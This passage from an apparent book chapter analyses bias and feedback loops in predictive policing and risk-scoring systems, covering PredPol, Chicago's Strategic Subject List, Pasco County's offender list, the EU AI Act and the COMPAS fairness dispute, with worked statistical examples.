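Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to ignore some of the discoveries from heavily patrolled areas. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if the second ball is the other colour. Let *s* be A's share of the balls. On an average day, the expected numbers of new records are:

$$\text{A: } \; s \times 0.6 \times (1-s) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \; (1-s) \times 0.4 \times s$$

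Both expressions contain *s*(1 − *s*), which cancels in their ratio. New records therefore arrive in a ratio of 60 to 40 whatever the current split of patrols, and the urn gradually settles at the same ratio. For example, if A gets 90% of the patrols, the officer keeps a tenth of the discoveries there and nine-tenths of those in B. That gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054 new records a day for A and 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036 for B, which is again 60 to 40.

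Instead of discarding records, a police force could keep them all and weight each discovery in inverse proportion to how often officers patrol the area where it was made. Statisticians weight survey responses the same way when some people were more likely than others to be asked.

The correction changes only the software's input data, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a simulated PredPol with Oakland's data, simulating a year of patrols 300 times with the correction and 300 times without. The split of patrols varied wildly from run to run until the correction was applied, after which it stayed around the right value but was still noisy.

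In practice, a force would need to know how often its officers patrol each area. Los Angeles did not know this because its patrol records conflicted. Every area would also need at least occasional patrols, because reweighting cannot recover crimes in places where nobody looked. The officer in the urn model always has some chance of visiting B, but PredPol sent officers only to the highest-ranked boxes.

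The correction also works only if officers look equally hard everywhere. Isaac cites a Los Angeles police commander's account that officers felt "hyper-alert" in PredPol's boxes. If they find more crimes per visit because they expect crime there, counting their visits will not remove the bias.

### When residents report crimes too

Most crime records begin with a victim or witness, not a patrol. Ensign and colleagues therefore extended their model so that residents of both areas report crimes every day, wherever the officer goes. They assumed that these reports match the true crime rates. If the software gives reports and discoveries equal weight, then A's share of the patrols, *x*, settles where new records arrive in the same proportion as the balls already in the urn:

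$$x = \frac{0.3x + 0.3}{0.1x + 0.7}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \sqrt{7} - 2 \approx 0.65$$

In the numerator, 0.3*x* comes from the officer's discoveries in A and 0.3 from residents' reports there. The denominator is the total of the new records from both areas. A now gets 65% of the patrols instead of the correct 60%, an error far short of a runaway. Thinning out the officer's discoveries as before, while keeping all the residents' reports, brings the share back to 60%.

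The feedback loop weakens as residents report more crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* reports that about 80% of reports come from victims and witnesses and 6% from police. With that mix, the urn model would settle at about 61 to 39. Patrols that discover extra crimes should therefore barely distort forecasts of burglary or car theft. In simulations by Ensign and colleagues, however, PredPol itself still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

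### The developers' reply and the arrests in Los Angeles

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that it did not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations in its forecasts (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*). HRDAG replied that the Oakland data also included drug crimes that had not led to an arrest. It had chosen drug crime because it could compare the police records with a health survey, and it said its argument applied to any biased records.

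The company had a good point about burglary and car theft, where the urn model also suggests that the loop is weak. But the police forces that bought the software could influence which crimes it forecast, as Piscataway's drug predictions show. Isaac quotes the writer Cathy O'Neil's account that police in Kent added nuisance crimes, such as public drunkenness, to the model in 2013. Officers usually find these crimes themselves.

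PredPol's co-founders Brantingham and Mohler, with the criminologist Matthew Valasik, also looked for bias in real arrests from the randomised trial in Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) compared who was arrested on days with the algorithm's map and on days with an analyst's. They found no statistically significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested, either across the three police divisions or inside the boxes.

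Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. In Southwest, the arrest rate was about the same in both, with 10.7 arrests per 100 crimes in the algorithm's boxes and 10.3 in the analysts'. In Foothill, the rate was lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5 compared with 14.9.

Unlike the Oakland study, this one examined real patrols, but it addressed a narrower question. Both maps relied on police records, so if those records were biased, officers could have made equally biased arrests on both kinds of day. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, and by their figures only 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public led to an arrest.

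The trial also could not have detected even a strong feedback loop, because the two maps alternated from day to day in the same divisions. If the algorithm's patrols had added extra crimes to the records, both the algorithm and the analysts would have used those records the next morning. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed to keep each method in its own set of districts for months and give each its own data.

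Isaac, who had worked on the Oakland study, challenged the finding in the thesis. Arrests of Black people in Southwest's boxes were 122% higher on the algorithm's days, and Isaac found a statistically significant increase in Black arrests per resident across the three divisions. The significance test is unreliable because it treated arrests per 100,000 residents as counts of arrests, which makes a few arrests in a small group look like strong evidence. In Foothill, only 3.4% of residents were Black. Since total arrests in the boxes roughly doubled, the 122% rise for Black people is also not much larger than the overall rise.

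Two of Isaac's other criticisms are stronger. First, a test that finds no significant difference does not show that there is none, particularly when it covers few arrests. Second, Brantingham and colleagues counted arrests for every kind of offence, although PredPol forecast only burglary, car theft and theft from cars. In Foothill, property crimes accounted for only about 11% of arrests, while minor offences such as loitering and drug possession accounted for over 41%. A map meant to prevent car theft could therefore affect many arrests for unrelated offences.

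### When victims do not call

Using only victims' reports would exclude the crimes that officers discover, but the forecasts could still be wrong. Akpinar and colleagues showed this with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

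Usaquén had the highest share of residents who were victims, 18%, and the lowest share of victims who reported the crime, 13%. In Kennedy, 13% of residents were victims and 28% of them reported it. That is about 2.3 reporting victims per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy, so Kennedy would look over 50% worse in police records even though it was safer.

Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey's figures, then deleted the ones that victims would not have reported. They trained one model much like PredPol's on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day, each model selected the 50 one-kilometre squares where it predicted the most crime. The simulated police never discovered crimes or deterred anyone, so there was no feedback loop.

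The model given all the crimes chose about the right number of squares in every district. The one given only reported crimes chose a fifth of the correct number in Usaquén and 26% too many in Kennedy. A square in Kennedy could be chosen with an average of 0.27 actual crimes a day, while one in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported crimes, needed 0.73. A simple moving average of past crimes had similar problems, so they were not unique to PredPol's formula.

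Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate mostly corrected the number of squares chosen per district, but the squares chosen within each district were often wrong. Suppose two squares in Rafael Uribe Uribe each have four crimes, and victims report one in the first square and none in the second. Dividing by the district's reporting rate of 0.15 gives estimates of 6.7 crimes and zero. To fix this, the city would need a reliable reporting rate for every square, which would require hundreds of separate surveys. Surveys also usually record where victims live, not where the crime happened.

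Akpinar and colleagues simulated the crimes in this study but took the differences in reporting from a real survey. They also generated the crimes with the same kind of model that they then used to forecast them, which favored the software. In a real city, errors in the model would add to the errors in the data.

The people who lost out included residents of Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and the forecasts sent too many patrols to some middle-class areas as well as some working-class ones. We cannot assume a fixed pattern in American cities either. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both the attacker and the victim were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. Uneven reporting can leave a poor neighbourhood with too many patrols or too few, and police records alone are not enough to tell which.

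### Looking for the loop in real data

Ensign and colleagues proved, for a model with two areas and one officer, that patrols can keep returning to the same area regardless of its true crime rate. The Oakland and Bogotá results come from simulations. Evidence from real police forces mostly covers single steps of this feedback loop, such as whether policing changes what residents report.

Isaac cites the economist Steven Levitt's study of 26 large American cities, which found that a 10% increase in police officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. Police can also discourage reports. Another study Isaac cites estimated that residents of Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. Both findings undermine Ensign and colleagues' assumption that residents'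 reports do not depend on policing. The Milwaukee result also suggests that abusive policing could lower the software's estimate of crime in a neighbourhood, so that victims there get less help.

Jabri comes closest to measuring the feedback loop with PredPol itself. Serious crime fell in the boxes assigned to officers, while reports of gunshots roughly doubled, rising by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes in a shift. PredPol used gunshot reports to choose future boxes, so that increase would tend to bring officers back. But it also used most of the serious crimes in Jabri's total, and those fell by much more than gunshot reports rose, so patrols probably made a box look safer overall in later forecasts.

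Akpinar and colleagues warn of a feedback loop that runs in the opposite direction from the one in Oakland. Patrols could be moved away from the places where they work, because the crimes they prevent never enter the records. If crime then returned, the force might send the patrols back, and the boxes could keep alternating. Jabri measured how patrols affected the records, but not how the changed records affected later maps.

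Recent research has not filled that gap. *FairSense* (2025) simulates how the fairness of machine-learning systems changes over time. Its policing example uses artificial crimes and follows Akpinar and colleagues in measuring over-policing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses real crime records from Baltimore, but assumes that they include every crime, that residents of all neighbourhoods are equally likely to report crimes and that patrols deter nobody. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* looks for areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of otherwise similar areas, but cautions that an unusual pattern does not prove that crimes are missing.

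A police force could learn more by sending a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen blocks. What officers found there would not depend on the software's earlier forecasts, so the force could check whether the maps increasingly differed from those findings. The random patrols would also give every block some chance of a visit, which Ensign and colleagues' correction requires. But they would take officers away from the blocks with the most reported crime, and some residents would be stopped on streets nobody had reason to suspect.

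## Chicago and Pasco County: lists of people expected to offend

Officers used PredPol's maps to choose where to patrol, and they might stop anyone who was there. The police in Chicago and the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, made lists of named people instead. Courts already used risk scores for defendants and prisoners, but someone could be on a police list without facing any charge.

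### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police began scoring people in 2012, hoping to reduce gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the scoring model, and federal grants of $3.8 million paid for the work. The police put the highest scorers on their Strategic Subject List.

The first version of Chicago's list was based on research showing that people with social ties to homicide victims are more likely to become victims themselves. The police had no record of friendships, so the researchers used arrests. If two people were arrested together and one later became a homicide victim, the other person had a first-degree link to the victim. Anyone arrested with that other person, but never with the victim, had a second-degree link. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains that the model counted each person's links over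 five years, gave recent ones more weight, and converted the total into a risk of dying by homicide. The formula was quadratic, so each extra link added more risk than the one before. Some people's calculated risk was thousands of times that of the general public, which was probably an artefact of the formula, and the developers capped the figure at 500 times.

That version predicted only who would become a victim. Later versions predicted who would be a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting within the next 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs to version 5: how often someone had been the victim of a shooting or a serious assault, their age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, any gang affiliation, and whether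 their involvement in crime was rising or falling.

Merging victims and offenders makes some statistical sense, since many people are both and a more common outcome is easier to predict. But a police commander could tell little from the merged score about what to do. A likely victim might need protection or drug treatment, while a likely shooter might call for an investigation, and the two could have the same score. Saunders and colleagues found the same problem in the first version, which did not separate violent people from those at risk from causes such as addiction or gambling.

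The police used the scores for both support and enforcement. A high score could lead to a "custom notification", which was supposed to connect people with social services, but anyone who received one could also face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The score was also one of ten criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution. Being shot counted towards a person's score, so it could help qualify them for that programme.

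### What happened to the 426 people on the first list

Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated a pilot that began in March 2013. The police put 426 people on the list and sent the names to district commanders.

After the list came out, Chicago had about four fewer homicides a month than its long-term trend implied. To check whether the list was responsible, the researchers repeated the calculation with false starting dates. The drop was at least as large when they used any of the six months before the real launch, so homicides were already falling before the list came out.

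To study the effect on individuals, the researchers needed similar people who were not on the list. The police had refused to choose people at random, but many people with high scores were still left off, because each district was to get its own top 20 and headquarters staff added and removed names using their own intelligence. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and used each person's record to estimate their probability *p* of being on the list. They gave each person a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), so someone with an 80% chance of being on the list counted as four people and someone with a 20% chance counted as a quarter of a person. The weighted group closely resembled the 426 people on the list, though it provided only as much information as 273 people would. Its risk scores were still somewhat lower, so the researchers made a further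 adjustment for that difference.

Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. But the study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. By its figures, the odds of getting shot could have been anywhere from about 60% lower to 75% higher for people on the list.

Only one of the five outcomes differed significantly between the groups. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 6.7. That estimate is based on nine arrested people on the list and five in the weighted comparison group. Testing five outcomes also makes it more likely that the one significant result was a fluke.

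Saunders and colleagues considered whether the list might have provoked violence or might have made arrests more likely after a shooting. They favoured the second explanation because police told them that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects when a shooting occurred. Officers also had more contact with people on the list, but this did not account for the extra arrests. A third possibility is that headquarters had used its intelligence to pick people whom detectives already suspected. The weighting could not correct for this because that intelligence was not in the data.

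If the study's explanation is right, officers took a list of likely murder victims and used it as a list of suspects. That may have helped solve some shootings, but it was a misuse of the score that was easy to foresee, because headquarters gave commanders almost no guidance. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their districts, and more than two-thirds did not mention the list. Most districts just told officers to contact the people on it. Only one of the 22 districts had a commander and a charity representative visit people to warn them of the danger and offer help.

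### Nearly 400,000 scores

The model was poor at finding future homicide victims. Only three of the 405 people who died by homicide in Chicago that year were on the list, and more than 99% of the 426 people on it survived the year. The list did better on a wider measure, as 29 people on it, or 6.8%, were victims of shootings or were arrested for them. The developers later said that 29% of the top 400 people in a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Even if that figure is correct, it does not show that the list prevented any violence. When RAND's evaluation of version 1 came out, the police announced that they were already using version 5. The inspector general found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

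By July 2018 the police had scores for 399,412 people. They scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, including for minor offences. People who had never been arrested had no score, even if they had been shot. This was a serious gap in a system meant partly to protect victims, since about a fifth of the homicide victims in RAND's study had no criminal record.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General also found that the police had left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019. Some records showed people committing crimes after they had died. An arrest could raise someone's score even if it didn't lead to a conviction. One district intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was a gang member, but according to the police's own data, 16% were.

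Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and from 2015 officers put them in arrest reports. Prosecutors, the mayor's office and the county sheriff had all received some scores, although senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, as their federal funding ran out. They had never obtained a copy of the model from the university.

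### Pasco County's points table

Pasco County, north of Tampa, has about half a million residents. Its sheriff, Chris Nocco, took office in 2011 promising to stop crimes before they happened. From 2015 his analysts kept a list of "prolific offenders", using a method much simpler than Chicago's. Nobody trained a model to reproduce a recorded outcome. The computer added up points from three years of police records, according to a table in the Pasco Sheriff's Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018):

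| Arrest | Points | Suspicion only |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime with a firearm, homicide, racketeering or human trafficking | 5 | 2.5 |
| Other priority violent crime, or burglary or car theft with a firearm or aggravating circumstances | 4 | 2 |
| Burglary or car theft | 3 | 1.5 |
| Major theft, most drug offences and some other crimes | 2 | 1 |
| Anything else | 1 | 0 |

To qualify, a person needed at least two arrests for crimes the office prioritized. Missed court dates and probation violations added to the score, as did appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a witness or victim. Gang membership raised the score by 10%. A teenager with two arrests for breaking into cars, whom police suspected of two more break-ins, would have 9 points, 3 for each arrest and 1.5 for each suspected break-in. Analysts reviewed the results by hand and chose the top 100 people, regardless of how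 likely the hundredth was to offend again. The office acknowledged in its manual that past behaviour "may or may not predict future behavior".

The method also created a feedback loop. Deputies were to visit everyone on the list at least once every three months and, under a "zero-tolerance" policy, arrest them for any crime. If deputies arrested the teenager twice for trivial offences, he would have 11 points and be more likely to stay on the list, even if he had not broken into another car.

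### Visits, citations and the sheriff's results

The manual described these visits as *focused deterrence*, a strategy in which police warn a small number of high-risk people that they will face swift punishment if they offend again, and usually offer them help to stop. Deputies were to hand out a card listing local services and explain that the alternative to reform was "relentless pursuit, arrest, and prosecution".

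*Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), found that the office had listed nearly 1,000 people in five years, at least a tenth of them under 18. That total includes some people the office selected by other methods, such as supposed leaders of criminal networks. Deputies had made more than 12,500 visits. They went to the home of Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old with one arrest, at least 21 times in about four months, although a state probation officer was already supervising him.

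Families also received citations for long grass and missing house numbers, and one teenager's mother was fined $2,500 for keeping five chickens in the backyard. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, told the reporters that his team used a tape measure on the lawns of people who would not cooperate. When two teenagers refused to come out of a house, the team arrested one boy's father, Robert Jones. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but Jones eventually moved his family to a neighbouring county. Two of the 21 families the reporters interviewed had no complaints about the visits and said they appreciated the help with their children.

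The Pasco Sheriff's Office (2020) defended the programme in a letter to the newspaper, saying that property crime had fallen by 35.6% between 2011 and 2019. McGrory and Bedi found a similar fall in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. The county's property crime figures would also improve if a burglar moved to a neighbouring county and continued to commit burglaries there.

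Some deputies seem to have wanted people to move away. Rodgers said his captain had ordered him to make people want to move. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the law firm that later sued the sheriff, quotes an email in which a deputy said the goal was to make people "move away or go to prison". One of that deputy's colleagues wrote in a performance review that his own greatest accomplishment was helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses, and his supervisor praised him. A former lieutenant told the reporters that managers asked squads at the end of every shift how many visits they had made.

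Much of this evidence comes from people in legal disputes with the sheriff, including Rodgers and the lieutenant. But the email and the performance review are internal documents that record what deputies thought their employer wanted. In the manual, by contrast, the preferred outcome was for people to stop committing crimes.

### The lawsuit and what the sheriff conceded

Four residents sued the sheriff in March 2021 with lawyers from the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. One was Dalanea Taylor, whom deputies had kept visiting after she left prison. The other three, including Jones, were parents of people on the list. A year later, the judge dismissed one of their claims, on equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*.

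In August 2024, in *Taylor v. Nocco*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that the sheriff's written policies were not unconstitutional in themselves. It found nothing in them stating that the visits were meant to intimidate. The court left for trial the question of whether deputies had violated the residents' rights in practice. By then the visits had almost stopped, falling from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022. The sheriff attributed the drop to staff shortages and a new focus on fentanyl. In 2023 his office started a list of "focused offenders" that used no scores but still allowed some visits.

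The two sides settled in December 2024, shortly before the trial. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), a sheriffs' insurance fund paid the residents $105,000. The sheriff confirmed that the programme had ended and promised not to start a "substantially similar" process of listing people and visiting them repeatedly without suspicion.

The agreement also states that deputies' visits went beyond the ordinary right to knock on someone's door, directly and substantially interfered with family relationships, and interfered with the residents' liberty. Wilson describes this as an admission that the programme violated the Constitution, which goes further than the text. The agreement says the visits to these four residents' homes interfered with what the Constitution protects, but also that the sheriff denies liability. His office later told Reason, for *Pasco County Sheriff Will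 End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024), that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe".

### Would a better model have helped?

In Chicago, better prediction would have been useful only if the police had known how to act on it. With a perfect model that named everyone who would be involved in a shooting in the next 18 months, commanders would have wasted less effort on people in no danger. They still would not have known who would be shot and who would do the shooting, or how to prevent either. Separate scores for victims and shooters would have distinguished the two groups, but to learn how to prevent shootings, the police needed to run trials of different responses, which they never did.

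A better model would have spared some people in Pasco. It might have dropped Taylor sooner, since by her account she had stopped breaking the law. But even with a perfect list of future burglars, the office would have sent deputies to measure the parents' lawns. The harm came mainly from what the office rewarded its deputies for doing, so this case fits the explanation in which a system serves its operator at other people's expense. The points table did make the visits easier to defend, because the office could call its choice of targets objective.

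### The case for lists

Serious violence is concentrated among a small number of people. In RAND's data, the 17,754 people with a link to a homicide victim were well under 1% of Chicago's population but accounted for 16% of its homicide victims. About 0.4% of them died by homicide within a year, compared with 0.003% of residents with no criminal record. A city with limited money for counselling, drug treatment or help with moving house could reasonably start with the people linked to a victim.

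There is also good evidence that focused deterrence can work when it includes such help. *An Assessment of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office's Focused Deterrence Strategy* (Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn, 2022) cites a research review which found that focused deterrence can reduce serious violent crime. Successful programmes usually involve social services and local residents as well as police. This evidence supports the intervention more than the algorithm. Saunders and colleagues note that earlier programmes used police and community knowledge to choose people, and that most studies measured crime across a whole area without following the individuals.

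Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn reviewed a second Pasco programme, which used federal money, excluded children and offered services. Nearly three-quarters of the people on its lists had no arrests or police stops while they were listed, and the lists did not seem to increase such contact. But the pandemic and a federal stop-work order cut the programme short, and the county had few services to offer, so the reviewers could not establish whether it reduced crime.

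How accurate a list needs to be also depends on what happens to the people on it. A false positive may waste a little money and embarrass someone if the list leads to an offer of counselling, but it can do serious harm if the list leads to deputies at the door at night. An agency that wants to help people could therefore set a low threshold and include many of them, but that becomes dangerous if officers can use the same list to choose whom to arrest, and Chicago's police gave every officer access to their list.

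### What the European Union bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some systems of this kind. It prohibits using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. Profiling means using personal data to judge someone's characteristics or likely behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

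The word "solely" narrows the ban. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a summary of the European Commission's non-binding guidance by the law firm CMS, explains that police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Such systems count as high-risk under the Act. The ban also does not cover predictions about companies or administrative offences. Forecasts of where crime will happen are excluded too, so the ban would not apply to a program like PredPol.

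The ban probably would not have stopped either American list. Pasco's points table may be too simple to count as AI, and analysts made the final choice. The first version of Chicago's list predicted who would become a victim, not who would commit a crime, though officers apparently used it to look for suspects.

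## COMPAS: rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

American courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial program that scores defendants and prisoners on the risk that they will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, now trades as equivant and keeps the calculations secret, so the courts are in much the same position as Chicago's police, who never had a copy of the model that scored people for them. In 2016 an argument broke out over whether COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and both sides used arrests to decide who had reoffended. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the argument with helping to propel research on fairness in algorithms.

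### What the score predicts

Officials complete a COMPAS report from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), a ruling on the program by Wisconsin's highest court, describes three risk scores, which cover the period before trial, *recidivism* (a return to crime) and violent recidivism. Each score ranks the defendant from 1 to 10 against a national comparison group, so a 7 does not mean a 70% risk. A separate part of the report covers needs such as housing and treatment for addiction.

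The company has disclosed only some of what goes into the scores. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, counted 137 questions, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says most of them assess needs and do not affect the risk score. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the violence score is a weighted sum of five quantities, including age, though the company's guide does not explain how the weights are calculated. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that race is not an input. However, the scores rely heavily on criminal history, which partly reflects where the police have made arrests.

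Northpointe's guide for practitioners says the recidivism score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". But when the company tested the score in 2009, it used a proxy, "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing". A judge deciding on bail mostly wants to know whether the defendant will hurt someone. Rearrest includes arrests for minor offences and arrests of innocent people, and it leaves out everyone who reoffends without getting caught.

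Many people who reoffend are never arrested for it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Those figures cover only crimes the police knew about, and victims report fewer than half of burglaries. If police solved 19.4% of reported burglaries, about 8% of all burglaries would lead to an arrest.

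Missed offences would do less damage if everyone had the same chance of being arrested for an offence. Suppose two people each commit ten burglaries in two years. One lives where each burglary carries an 8% chance of arrest, and the other where the chance is 4%. The first has a 57% chance of at least one arrest, and the second has a 34% chance. A model that predicts rearrest well will rate the first person as much riskier, although the two behave identically.

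### The argument over Broward County

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, where courts used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted anyone arrested again within two years as a recidivist, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

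For the main comparison, the reporters had two years of records on 7,214 people. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and the reporters treated anything above low as a prediction of rearrest. These are the results for Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
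| Of those not arrested again, share rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| Of those rated low, share arrested again | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

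Northpointe cited the fifth row. A medium or high score was followed by rearrest about equally often in both groups, so a judge had no reason to read such a score differently for a Black defendant. Other critics of ProPublica reached a similar conclusion by comparing rearrest rates at each score. ProPublica also found that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. It put two people of the same race in the right order about 62% of the time.

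The last row shows that Black defendants with low scores were arrested again somewhat more often than white defendants with low scores. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), which measured how long people went without a new arrest, found a gap of up to 6.5 percentage points in the low-risk group, too large to be plausibly due to chance. The gap remained after accounting for people who returned to custody and so had less opportunity to be arrested.

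### Why both sides were right

ProPublica looked at defendants who were not arrested again and asked how many had been rated risky, while Northpointe looked at defendants rated risky and asked how many were arrested again. A defendant who does not intend to commit a crime has good reason to care about the first number, but a judge who has a defendant's score needs the second.

Chouldechova showed that a score usually cannot be equal across groups on both counts. Let *p* be the base rate of rearrest in a group. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people not arrested again whom the score flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people arrested again whom it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are arrested again. Then:

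$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The formula follows from the definitions of its terms. The score correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the whole group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is falsely flagged. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who are not arrested again, gives the false positive rate.

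In a hypothetical example, a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the police arrest 500 people again, a base rate of 50%. The score correctly flags 300 of them. Since 60% of its flags are correct, it must flag 500 people in all, including 200 of the 500 who were not arrested again, or 40%. In the second group, the base rate is 30%. The score correctly flags 180 of the 300 people arrested again and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, or about 17%. Even though nobody treated the groups differently, people who were not arrested again were more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belonged to the first group.

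In Broward, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once the PPVs were close. But the formula did not require all of that imbalance to be in the false positive rate. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again. If it had flagged the same share of white defendants who were arrested again, with their PPV unchanged, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23%. The gap would have shrunk because more white defendants were wrongly flagged, which few people would consider an improvement.

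The other remedies have drawbacks too. Chouldechova calculated that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white level while keeping the PPVs equal would require the score to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested, up from 28%. Alternatively, a court could use different cut-offs for Black and white defendants, but then flagged defendants in the two groups would have different chances of rearrest.

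Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores expressed as probabilities, with no cut-off. Their first condition is that 30% of the people scored at 30% risk should be rearrested in each group, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who are not rearrested should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are rearrested should too. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those is nearly true. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

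The false positives can still do harm. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives one sentence to people with low scores and a longer one to everyone else. Among people who are not arrested again, the average sentences of Black and white defendants would differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With Broward's rates and an extra twelve months, these Black defendants would serve about two and a half months longer on average than their white counterparts. The gap in false positive rates also persisted among defendants with few previous offences.

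### A perfect score for the wrong outcome

Every figure in the table depends on whether the police arrested someone. A man who burgled three houses and was never caught might be one of ProPublica's false positives, and a woman arrested for something she did not do might be counted by Northpointe as a correct prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues define recidivism as "future arrest" and treat arrests as the correct answers that a score should match. Their proof would work equally well for actual offending, but nobody has the data on offending needed to apply it.

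The Oracle Test is to ask what would still be wrong if a model predicted its proxy perfectly. If COMPAS predicted exactly whom the police would arrest again, it would have no false positives or false negatives, which would resolve ProPublica's complaint. Every flagged person would be arrested again, as Northpointe wanted, and all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions would hold. But if police caught the burglar in the heavily policed district and missed the equally active one elsewhere, COMPAS would flag only the first burglar. It would pass every fairness test in the dispute and still mislead judges about who was dangerous.

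Chouldechova acknowledged this limitation in the original paper, writing that fairness tests that use arrests may be misleading if police catch offenders in one group more often than in another. She later helped work out how misleading such tests can be.

### Counting people who were not caught

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how the Broward results would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. For simplicity, they assumed that the police had caught every Black defendant who reoffended. This assumption is false, but the conclusions depend mainly on the difference between the groups.

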